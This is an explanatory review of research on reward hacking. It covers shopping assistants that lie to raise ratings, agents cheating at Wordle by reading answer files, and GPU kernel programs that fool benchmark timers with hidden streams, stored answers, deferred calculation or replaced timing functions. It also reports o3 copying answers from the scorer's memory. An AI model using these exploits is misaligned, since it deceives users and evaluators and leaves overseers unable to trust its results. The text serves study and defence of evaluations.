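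Over 20 trials, the recommenders with an outer loop became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent. At lower accuracy, those with an outer loop changed their audience less than those without one. Context swapping didn't work well in this simulation.

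### Ratings that come too early

Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on instant ratings, and the assistants raised their ratings by making false claims. This is what *MONA* classes as a single-step exploit, because the assistants didn't need to prepare anything.

The researchers also tested assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. In each task, the assistant could see a table listing three options with their prices and eight features, and the customer had to ask about them. The assistants were Llama language models, and a larger Llama model played the customer. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations for training. As in the shopping task, the simulated customer rated the conversation either immediately or after learning something about the outcome.

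Both of the other tasks gave the same pattern as shopping, with only the later ratings leaving customers better off.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating depends on. An immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the assistant can raise by exaggerating. A later rating also depends on an outcome that another model simulates. If that model determines whether a television has 8K resolution without using the assistant's claims, the assistant can't improve the outcome by lying, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

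They then ran a study with 200 people. Each person shopped for a product with an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask an assistant about its features and price. The person rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product they had bought met the requirement. Buyers then chose whether to keep it or return it, which gave the regret rate. True utility ranges from −1, for buying an unsuitable product, to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable one. The averages were:

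| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest assistant. People who used the other assistant got a true utility of −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

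The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model scored 0.44, an assistant trained on immediate ratings for shopping advice scored 0.43, and one trained on later ratings scored 0.50.

The experimenters created an opportunity to lie by hiding the product table from customers and collecting ratings before customers could learn the truth, but they didn't plant a particular lie. The study is unusual because it varies when the reward arrives and finds that training then produces different behaviour. But the later ratings also used more information, which probably matters more than the delay, since a customer who waited a week without opening the box would be just as easy to fool. The researchers also trained a separate assistant for each condition, so the results don't show that a trained assistant can detect when people will rate it.

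In the shopping study, participants asked a few set questions, received prepared replies, and learned the outcome immediately. Most real advice is more complex, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop over many stages.

### Rewards that measure too little

A customer's immediate rating leaves out everything that happens afterwards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the term "scope" for this kind of error, where a proxy measures the right thing over too little time or space. They tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, training agents of different sizes on each. Only one of the nine had a scope error, and it involved space rather than time. A traffic controller was rewarded for the speed of cars near the point where a side road joined a highway, while the true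 objective was to reduce journey times and acceleration for everyone. With larger networks, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward dropped.

The experiment could easily have made the reward depend on the time of day, for example by measuring speed only during rush hour. An agent might then have held cars back until the measurement ended.

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of these it fell suddenly. In another traffic task, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let cars join the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped cars on the side road, which let the many cars already on the highway go faster, but the stopped cars never arrived. To learn this exploit, the agent has to give some weight to later reward, but it doesn't have to track any schedule.

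In the traffic simulation, the true reward also fell when agents could control their acceleration more precisely, while the proxy stayed about the same. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, an agent trained on a proxy that undervalued smooth flying improved on the true reward at first, then got worse with more training. Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, so checking the correlation would have given a designer little warning.

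One of the five cases involves the timing of actions. An agent set social-distancing rules during a simulated epidemic, and its reward covered public health and the economy but not political consequences. A larger network tightened the rules earlier than a smaller one, before many patients needed intensive care. This kept both intensive-care use and the average strictness of the rules low. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure because the public may resent strict rules when few people seem ill. A designer who cared less about politics might consider it good planning. The agent had learned to act before a delayed consequence, but the delay came from the epidemic, not from how the reward was measured.

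Some agents also found an exploit that nobody had planted. Another version of *Riverraid* rewarded agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. A bug in the simulator let the plane stop at the start of the level while the game continued, so these agents collected reward for surviving without flying anywhere. They didn't need to track time, because every step of survival earned the same reward.

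## Tests of language-model agents over repeated games and long tasks

The agents in the experiments so far learned through changes to their weights. A language model might also learn a reward schedule without further training, from a record of earlier attempts and their scores in its prompt. It would have to use the scores, and researchers disagree about whether language models do.

### Learning from scores in the prompt

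In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models can learn from the scores on their earlier attempts. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 played the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. The model had 50 attempts at each problem. Before each attempt, it saw its earlier ones, with each step scored from 0 to 3. A second copy of GPT-4.1 assigned the scores by judging whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. The prompt alternated between asking for an answer unlike any earlier one and asking for the best answer the model could give based on its highest-scoring attempts.

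With this method, the model solved 90 percent of 100 problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. It solved 49 percent when it made independent attempts and a checker picked out any correct one. With two methods that used written comments on earlier attempts instead of scores, it solved 47 and 44 percent.

Some of the gain could come from telling the model to try something new. Song and colleagues checked this by removing the scores and asking only for new answers, and the model did significantly worse. It also did worse when they set every score to 0, but this second comparison isn't neutral, because the zeros would suggest to the model that even its best attempts had failed.

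In another test, the model tried to write the abstracts of scientific papers that came out after its training ended, and its score depended on how much of the real text it matched. Its scores kept improving over 200 attempts, while those from independent sampling soon stopped improving. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so it was probably using the scores to guide its attempts.

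Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached a different conclusion by changing the scores but not the attempts. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Two consist of short programming problems, and the third, ScienceWorld, is a text game about school science experiments. The model tried each programming problem 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times, with a record of earlier attempts in its prompt. The record contained true scores, reversed scores that labelled the best attempts as the worst, random scores, or no scores.

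All four versions of the record improved on independent attempts by similar margins. On the programming problems, results were on average 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points better with true scores than with random or missing ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, but in one comparison the margin of error allowed for a benefit of up to 13 points. Results on these problems were slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones.

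In a second test, six models saw five fixed attempts at each programming problem, with true, random or reversed scores. Seeing the attempts improved the results in 147 of 360 model-problem pairs, but true scores beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of these. The researchers treated a tie as a sign that the scores didn't matter, which makes the low count less striking. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would have come first in about a third of the 147 pairs by chance, so ties were probably common. A tie on a very easy or very hard problem is weak evidence of whether a model uses scores.

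Kwon and colleagues also investigated what the model does with its record. They gave Qwen3.5-9B ten earlier programs for a problem, sampled 500 new answers, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten:

| What the model saw | Answers that repeated a stored program |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Ten programs without scores | 34.3% |
| Ten programs with true scores | 30.5% |
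| Ten programs, all with a score of 0 | about 27% |
| Ten programs with true scores, and a request for something different | about 30% |
| A written summary of what had gone wrong | about 12% |

The model repeated programs roughly twice as often when it was shown them, and neither failing scores nor an explicit request reduced the repetition much. The order of the programs had a larger effect than the scores. When the researchers moved the best program to the end of the record, the model repeated it in 13.2 percent of its answers, up from 3.0 percent.

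Kwon and colleagues gave the model examples made by mixing lines from two programs. Most of the mixed programs didn't run, but they helped the model as much as intact ones. Programs written for a different problem made its answers worse. The researchers conclude that the model imitates relevant examples more than it learns from reward.

### What could explain the disagreement

The comparisons with independent attempts may be part of the explanation, because the model makes those attempts without a record of earlier ones. Such a record helps even when its scores are wrong, so some of the rise from 49 to 90 percent in the Game of 24 may have come from the record rather than the scores.

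The form of the scores may matter too. In the Game of 24, a score after each step shows where an attempt went wrong, while a single score for a whole program doesn't. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", reversing the labels did hurt performance, so the model could evidently use the feedback, at least when it came in words.

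The studies also used different models. In ScienceWorld, Song's team used GPT-4.1 mini, which improved over repeated attempts and ended about 20 percent ahead of the other methods. Qwen3.5-9B's average score in the game was negative in some tests, so its record may have contained few successes to learn from. Kwon and colleagues didn't test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from rewards in their prompts.

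For hidden timing, the most important difference may be how much the model can work out without the scores. A programming problem describes what the program should do, so a capable model can often judge its own attempt. Nothing in the parcel robot's task would reveal that an inspector comes every fifth step, so a model would have to learn this from the payments. The programming results suggest that a model might continue with its earlier actions after those actions began to score poorly, but they don't show that it would miss such a pattern.

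### Training a model to use earlier attempts

An agent may have to give up reward at first to find a schedule, as when the parcel robot works for ten steps to learn the gap between payments. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained language models with ORBIT, a method that gives a model three attempts at the same task and keeps the earlier attempts in its prompt. ORBIT rewards the total number of successes, so training can reinforce a failed first attempt if the information it provides leads to success later.

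They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on two it hadn't trained on. In Maze, the model sees only the squares around it. In Mastermind, it has to deduce a hidden sequence from hints about its guesses. The table shows how often the model succeeded on its third attempt:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
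| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

A version with 14 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-5.2. Larger models gained most on the third attempt, while their success on the first rose only slightly or fell. Lin and colleagues suggest the larger models may have used the first attempt to gather information.

These results show that training can improve a model's use of its earlier attempts. They don't isolate the effect of rewards, because the record of those attempts also included the maze's walls and Mastermind's hints. A harder test would use a schedule that appeared only in the scores.

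The same training could also encourage exploits that take several attempts. ORBIT can reinforce an action that lowers the reward in the first attempt but makes cheating possible in the third. MONA is designed to prevent this kind of learning.

### Cheating in repeated games of Wordle

The ten-game runs in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* show how cheating develops when a model remembers earlier games. In *Wordle*, a player guesses a five-letter word from coloured hints. The experimenters also gave the model access to a set of folders, where they hid a file containing the answer, and the model could open files without using up a guess. The program recorded a hack whenever the model read that file, so nobody had to judge its intentions from its behaviour.

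GPT-5-codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all cheated in some of their 20 runs, often only after playing several games, winning some and losing others. After cheating once, a model was almost certain to cheat again, although the overall rate of cheating was far lower. The experimenters call this hacking "addictive".

Reward is only one possible explanation for the repetition. The first hack also gives the model information about where to find the answer, which makes the next hack easier. In one case, Gemini reasoned that it had decrypted a useful file in the previous game and might be able to do so again. The model might also be imitating its own earlier behaviour, as Qwen3.5-9B did with its stored programs. And some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start, in which case hacks would cluster even if one didn't cause the next.

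To help separate these explanations, experimenters could give copies of the same model identical records of earlier games, except that one record includes a hack and the other a harmless discovery of the file's location. If both copies then cheated equally often, knowing the location would be enough to explain the cheating. Experimenters could also vary whether the earlier hack led to a win, to test the effect of reward.

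Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.5 never cheated in the ten-game runs, but this may have been because they didn't find the file. In another *Wordle* test, both always read the answer file when the prompt gave its location and never did when they had to look for it. In games with bugs planted in the code, Qwen3.6-plus exploited a bug in 50 percent of runs and Kimi-K2.5 in 40 percent.

Most models cheated more often when they had fewer guesses and less often when the answer file was harder to find. Both results are consistent with the break-even comparison between honest work and an exploit.

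Reading the answer file worked equally well at any point in any game, so a model could discover the file in its fourth game without having learned anything about timing.

### Larger programs and the gap between tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 30 longer programming tasks, from writing a program that reads a simple data format to writing an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as it works. The visible tests check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as the specification requires.

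For a database, for instance, a visible test might ask the program to join two tables, and another might ask it to group rows. A hidden test might require both in one query. The researchers use the difference between the pass rates as their measure of reward hacking:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The agents nearly always passed most of the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the program, measured by the number of lines in a reference solution. These solutions ranged from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, it would rise by about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

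One agent's "compiler" passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run, but this agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answer for each test. An earlier version was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

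The table took some preparation, so it resembles a slow exploit. However, the agent could run the visible tests at any time, and the exploit didn't depend on when they ran. Selection by the search program also contributed to the result, much as selection between learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate pieces of code that worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information about the tables. An agent that can't build a coherent system could produce such a program without trying to cheat. Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, which fits that explanation.

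Zhao and colleagues argue that every hidden test follows from the specification, so a positive gap shows the agent satisfied the visible tests better than the designer's aim. This fits a broad definition of reward hacking, but the measure therefore counts ordinary mistakes as well as exploits. The gap's rise with program size may come mainly from the greater difficulty of making many parts work together.

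Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do the work once it received feedback on it. On the compiler task, however, the gap rose by 25 points. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably reduce the gap either, and in some settings the worst cases became more severe.

### Exploit attempts over hours of work

*SWE-Marathon* uses 20 very large tasks, such as rewriting a system in another programming language, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Its developers tested 13 combinations of a language model and an agent program, which gives the model tools and manages its work. Each combination attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs in all.

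In 13.8 percent of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the scoring program or reading a solution file. In 10.2 percent, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these attempts earned reward, including those that took 30 to 40 steps or more. These longer attempts used less than half as much text as honest work on the same tasks.

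The failure of these exploits is better evidence of strong checks than of restraint by the agents. Before release, the developers had an agent try to cheat on the tasks and fixed the weaknesses it found. The final checks also looked for signs of tampering. The developers then used a language model to help search the records for exploits, so they could have missed any that left no trace. They describe their rates as lower bounds.

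Among the models with 200 runs, GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. The agent program around the model also seemed to affect reward hacking. In a smaller set of failed runs, reward hacking accounted for 57 percent of GPT-5.5's failures with one agent program and 24 percent with another. A difference between two agents therefore can't always be attributed to the models alone.

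Reinforcement learning may make exploits more common. The Reward Hacking Benchmark (Thaman, 2026) tests agents that use tools, including on chains of linked tasks. According to Zhao and colleagues, its comparison of two sibling models found that reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. Because this comparison is about training, it doesn't show whether longer chains cause more exploits or whether the models detected when rewards arrived.

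*SWE-Marathon* has one hidden timing rule, a time limit that the agents don't know. Running out of time accounted for 31 percent of the 526 failures that its developers could attribute to the agents. An agent couldn't learn the limit from experience, because each run was separate. To test whether an agent can learn it, the developers could let the agent repeat a task with a record of when its earlier attempts were cut off, then check whether it finished just before the limit.

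### An experiment with a secret schedule

None of these benchmarks varies a secret reward schedule. An experiment could do this by giving a language model the parcel robot's choice. In each round, the model would decide whether to sort parcels or idle, then see its score. Idling would score 0. Sorting would score 9 if an inspector came in that round and −1 otherwise. The experimenters would tell the model that the owner wants it to sort in every round, but they wouldn't mention the inspector's schedule. They would also keep the model's weights fixed and prevent it from reading the scoring program.

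The record would start with 50 rounds of random choices and the resulting scores. A model that had produced the record itself might keep repeating its own rhythm. Random choices would leave no rhythm to imitate, so the model would have to use the scores to find the schedule.

In some runs, the inspector would come every fifth round, and in others, the same number of inspections would come at random times. With random inspections, sorting would earn an average of 1 per round, so a model would score highest by sorting every round. With regular inspections, it would score highest by sorting only once every five rounds. If the model sorted less often under the regular schedule, and skipped sorting mainly between inspections, it would be using the timing against the owner's wishes.

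A third set of runs would state the schedule in the prompt. If a model exploited the schedule only when it was stated, the model would apparently be unable to infer a hidden one. If the model sorted in every round even when it knew the schedule, its honest behaviour with a hidden schedule wouldn't show that it had failed to infer the schedule.

The experimenters would then change the interval from five rounds to seven without telling the model. Over the next 35 rounds, three possible responses would earn very different amounts:

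| Behaviour after the change | Total score | Rounds of sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Continue sorting every fifth round | 3 | 7 |
| Sort in every round | 15 | 35 |
| Sort only when the inspector comes | 45 | 5 |

A model that detected the missing payments could sort in every round until it found the new interval, then go back to idling between inspections. The experimenters could also scramble the displayed scores in some runs. If the model's behaviour didn't change, it probably wasn't using the scores.

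The experimenters could use the same game to test slow exploits by adding an action that lowers the score for several rounds before raising it. They could vary this delay while keeping the total number of rounds fixed. They could then keep the delay fixed and vary the total, to find out how much of any increase in exploits comes from the longer task alone.

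## Exploits recorded in real training and evaluation runs

The clearest records of timing exploits outside purpose-built experiments come from language models that write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). A computer can measure a kernel's speed automatically, so developers use speed to reward models in training and to compare them.

### How a speed test works

A typical task gives the model a slow but correct program, such as one that multiplies two large tables of numbers, and asks for a faster one that gives the same answers. The evaluation harness, which runs and scores the model's work, then follows a fixed sequence. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe one with four stages:

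1. The harness compiles the program. If this fails, the program earns 0.
2. It runs the program and the original on the same inputs and compares their answers. A mismatch also earns 0.
3. It runs the program three times as a warm-up, because the first runs on a GPU are often slower.
4. It runs the program 100 times with a timer on and takes the median time.

The reward then rises with the speedup, which is a baseline program's time divided by the new program's time.

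The designers want a program that does the whole calculation quickly on every run. But this harness compares answers and measures time in separate stages, so a program can score higher by doing the calculation for the comparison and skipping it while the timer runs.

Suppose a program that recalculates its answer on every run takes 10 milliseconds each time. With one run for the correctness check, it does the calculation 104 times during the test. A second program does the calculation once, during the check, then stores the answer and returns it in 0.1 milliseconds on every later run. It appears to be 100 times as fast, but a customer who gave it new data would get the old answer.

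The model writes this program in one response, so MONA wouldn't prevent the exploit, even though the program behaves differently from one run to the next.

### Work that the timer misses

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write fast kernels for KernelBench, a public benchmark with 250 tasks. Each training prompt contained two earlier programs, their speedups, and an instruction to work out why one was faster before writing a new program. The new program's speedup was the reward used to update the model's weights. The model could therefore learn from scores both from its prompt and through weight updates.

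In the first version of this training, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8 percent) avoided being fully timed by creating extra streams, the queues from which a GPU takes its work, and running their calculations there. The harness measured only the time between two markers on the main stream, one placed before the program's work and one after it. Because the main stream was nearly empty, the GPU reached the second marker while the calculations were still running on the other streams.

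The programs seemed to give an 18-fold speedup overall, but the calculations ran no faster. Li and colleagues fixed the harness by making the main stream wait for all the others before it reached the second marker. They report that changing the prompt's instructions was not enough. With this fix and several other safeguards, the final model's programs had an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

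Users on GitHub found another exploit, which postpones the calculation until the timer has stopped. The program returns an object that looks like a table of answers but contains only the inputs and a method for calculating the result. The calculation starts only when the harness compares this object with the correct answers. The fix is to check, before the timer stops, that the output is an ordinary table that already occupies memory on the GPU.

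Some programs stored each answer under the memory address of its input and returned that answer again when a later input had the same address. The new input could contain different numbers, making the stored answer wrong, but the correctness check allows small errors, and in a few cases the old answer was close enough to pass.

The model also learned to make the task smaller, for example by processing fewer items at once, which was an exploit unrelated to timing.

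Li and colleagues added safeguards to the training as well as the harness. When a reward jumped, a second model inspected the program, using the three most similar cases from a growing database of known hacks. They also capped how far any reward could differ from the average, so that a huge speedup, real or false, couldn't dominate the training. For speedups above 3x, they repeated the measurement on another GPU. This catches random timing errors, but an exploit that works on one GPU would probably work on another.

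### Programs that work only for the check

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of exploits. The team, at the chip maker NVIDIA, built a benchmark of 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. Its harness runs each program 10 times as a warm-up and 50 times with the timer on, and does this three times. To set a standard for other programs to beat, the team had AI agents compete over several rounds. The agents submitted programs to the harness and could build on valid programs from earlier rounds.

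The harness and a language model that reviewed the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for reward hacking. Lin and colleagues sort the exploits into three families:

| Family | What the program does | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Sends work to a stream or process thread that the timer doesn't cover | Ban extra streams, count threads, wait for unfinished work |
| Stored state | Calculates during the correctness check, then skips the work while the timer runs | Check several random inputs, move the inputs to new addresses before each timed run |
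| Environment manipulation | Replaces the timing function, or calculates with less precision than the task requires | Confirm that the timing function hasn't changed, allow smaller errors |

They place postponed calculation in the second family and block it by accepting only ordinary tables as output.

One program used a feature that records GPU operations to replay later, but it sent its calculation to a stream that the recording didn't cover. On the first pass, the GPU did the calculation and filled the output with correct answers, which passed the check. The timed runs only replayed the empty recording, so they finished almost immediately and left the old answers in place.

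Lin and colleagues call this kind of exploit particularly sophisticated, but a programmer could create the same fault by forgetting to specify the right stream. If an agent makes this mistake and gets an excellent score, later agents may copy the program even though no one planned an exploit.

To stop programs from reusing stored answers, the harness copies the inputs to a slightly different memory address before each timed run, so a program that recognises inputs by address no longer finds a match. It also clears the GPU's fast memory. A program could still recognise the numbers themselves, so the language model that reviews the code also checks for that kind of reuse.

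The numbers of rejected submissions show that timing exploits were only part of the problem:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Using too little precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on other streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored answers | 67 | 1.6% |

Using less precision doesn't depend on when the harness measures anything, and replacing a timing function falsifies the clock rather than adapting to its schedule. Excluding these two kinds of exploit leaves 196 submissions, about 5 percent of the total, that took advantage of when the harness measured time or checked answers, assuming each rejected submission is counted only once. The true share could be higher because the count includes only exploits that the defences caught.

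The defences also restrict legitimate programs. Running independent calculations on separate streams can make a program faster, but the defences rule this out. Some legitimate programs may therefore be unable to match the standard they have to beat, because the method that sets it can use extra streams. Lin and colleagues accept this restriction because large calculations usually gain little from extra streams. *CUDA-L1* instead waits for the extra streams to finish, which is less restrictive but requires the harness to identify every stream.

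The harness can also disadvantage programs written without PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, on tasks that need more than half of the GPU's memory. The harness itself relies on PyTorch, which may hold on to memory after a calculation has finished with it.

*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend chips, includes defences against the same kinds of exploit, so the weaknesses aren't specific to NVIDIA's hardware. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside a working language-model server. Hidden work then either delays the server's response or leaves the next calculation with wrong numbers, and a stored answer soon becomes wrong because the server's data keep changing. This ties the score more closely to what users want, a server that responds quickly and correctly.

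### How the reward changes the exploits

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with and without a check for hacking to test how hacking changes during training, which the *SOL-ExecBench* figures don't show. PyTorch programs run in "training mode" by default but can also run in "evaluation mode". One kernel-writing model produced a program that skipped the real calculation in training mode, which made the program look faster than it was.

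Liu and colleagues built a harness that runs each program in both modes and records which of the model's kernels the GPU actually executes. They gave no credit for correctness to programs that failed this check. Training stopped producing real improvements after about 50 steps without the check, but the model kept improving for much longer when it was used. On one set of KernelBench tasks, the share of a larger model's programs that hacked the reward fell from about 20 percent at the start to about 3 percent.

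This is good evidence that the reward influences how much a model hacks. The evidence isn't specific to timing, because the check also catches programs that contain a kernel but never use it. A model can write such a program by copying the original code and adding an unused kernel, which makes it look as if the model has done the task.

Tehrani and colleagues found mostly this kind of cheating when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels. They list six types of hack, none of which relies on the gap between the correctness check and the timed runs. In some programs, for example, a kernel only copied the original program's answer or added zeros to it.

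The reward Tehrani and colleagues used may help explain why. It can't exceed 1, and a correct program that only matches the baseline's speed already earns about 0.55. A false 18-fold speedup would earn less than twice as much, whereas it would earn 18 times as much if the reward were simply the speedup. The reward therefore gave the model a stronger incentive to fake a correct kernel than to fake a very fast one. But the researchers didn't vary the reward to test this, and they also used static analysis and another language model to detect hacks.

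### Models that can see the scoring code

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes similar behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In 6 of 24 runs of a task that asked for a fast kernel, o3 tampered with the timer or copied the answer from the scoring program.

One program written by o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the function that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

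In another task, o3 had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the final weights almost the same. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* points out that a program can copy the finished weights and skip the training. According to METR, o3 hacked the reward in all 21 runs, for example by calculating the answer in advance and storing it.

Both tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which the model can see the whole scoring function. o3 hacked the reward in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4 percent), compared with 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. The fine-tuning task accounts for more than half of the RE-Bench cases, but even without it, the RE-Bench rate would be about 23 times the HCAST rate.

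METR suggests that seeing the scoring code may have made it easier to bypass and given the model the idea of doing so. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder than the HCAST tasks, and the model used a different agent program on them. METR also searched for hacks differently. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores and then every run of the tasks where they had found hacking. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. An experimenter would have to run the same tasks with and without visible scoring code to isolate its effect.

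Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. METR added different instructions to the fine-tuning task and ran each version 20 times, counting how often the model's first response described a plan to hack the reward:

| Instruction | Responses with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| Original task | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
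| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs, so the table doesn't show that any of the instructions helped or did harm.

METR notes that these evaluations gave o3 no reward for its score. The model presumably learned to cheat during its original training and then did the same on a new task. METR's human test-takers rarely cheated, though a few occasionally failed to start their own clock on time.

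Researchers have continued to find reward hacking in newer models. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models exploit the tests in realistic software optimization tasks, even when an honest solution exists. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found six confirmed hacks that remained after its developers added hidden tests and a stronger baseline. These results don't show whether reward hacking is growing, because the tasks and detection methods differ from METR's.

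### What happens when the harness changes

If an agent has adapted to the timing of a test, its exploit should change when the timing does. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives an example. One AI agent, the "hacker", looked for ways to cheat the harness, while another, the "fixer", repaired each weakness. In part of this contest, the harness and the exploit changed as follows:

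| What the harness checked | What the hacker's program did |
|---|---|
| Answers before the timed runs only | Gave correct answers during the check and zeros during the timed runs |
| Answers on every timed run, using the same input | Calculated the answer once and returned it every time |
| Answers on every timed run, using a new input each time | Three further attempts failed |

The hacker's programs adapted to each new arrangement, and each repair closed the loophole that the last program had used. The repairs also made the test harder to run, because each input took up about 8 gigabytes and the harness had to create and delete them one at a time. A separate evaluation with Anthropic's Opus model still found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the CPU and gave the GPU only tiny tasks, so a timer that measured only GPU work showed a false speedup.

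This is stronger evidence of adaptation to timing than a single successful exploit. But the hacker's job was to find weaknesses, so the contest shows what a capable agent can do when it tries to cheat and provides little evidence of how often an agent would cheat when asked to write a fast program.

Live competitions have a similar problem. *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, a repair proposed by nataliakokoromyti, describes a harness that timed 15 calls to each program. A program could do all 15 calculations in one call and return stored answers in the other 14, so the harness would report about one fifteenth of the real time per call. The proposed repair times each call separately. This exploit requires more knowledge of the schedule than storing a single answer does, because the program has to group the right number of calls, much as the parcel robot has to count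 five steps. However, a person could have found the loophole as easily as an agent.

Another competition entry took 1.2 milliseconds to solve a mathematical problem, while the runner-up took 7.1. The entry reused stored results, and the organisers later dropped it from their leaderboard. Twinkle, an AI agent that worked with the entrant, gives a first-hand account in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* and points out that the file's name contained the word "reuse" all along.

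The Stanford researchers who maintain KernelBench have also found that new exploits appear after they block the old ones, and are often harder to detect. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, recommends inspecting any high-scoring program and comparing its speed with the hardware's theoretical limit. Lin and colleagues likewise calculate a minimum possible time for each task, and a program that beats it triggers an inspection. This kind of check can reveal an exploit nobody has seen before, but only if the false speedup is large enough to look impossible.

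### How did the models know about the timing?

These records show programs whose behaviour fits the order of measurement and fails the designer's aim. They are much less clear about how the models came to write them. A model could learn from its rewards that certain programs score well, read the timing code, or know about the exploit from the text it saw in its original training. In most cases, more than one of these explanations is possible:

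| Record | Where the model could have learned about the timing |
|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | Scores during training, scored programs in the prompt, earlier knowledge of KernelBench or GPU timing |
| *SOL-ExecBench* | Results of submissions, other agents' programs, earlier knowledge of similar tests |
| o3 on RE-Bench | The visible scoring code, or habits from its original training |
| Live GPU competitions | The public scoring code, earlier exploits |

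In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report finding programs that manipulated the timer in a competition setting. They confirm that the evaluation code was public, so an agent could read the rules directly.

*CUDA-L1* is the best candidate for an exploit learned from reward, because its training prompt contained scored programs but not the timing code. But the model may not have worked out how the timer operated. Programmers often use extra streams for legitimate reasons, so the model could have tried them as an ordinary way to save time. Programs whose work the timer happened to miss would have earned the highest rewards, and training would have made similar programs more common. The model would have learned which code scored well without learning why, much as the boat in *CoastRunners* could have learned to circle for points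 without learning when the targets returned.

As researchers publish more exploits, it becomes harder to rule out that a model already knew about an exploit before the run. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collected 15 known KernelBench exploits from public reports, 11 of which attack the timing or the correctness check. The experimenters gave these to Gemini 3.1 Pro as hints and had it attempt attacks without seeing the scoring code. A newer model may have been trained on the same reports during its original training, and it would then not need hints or experience with the harness.

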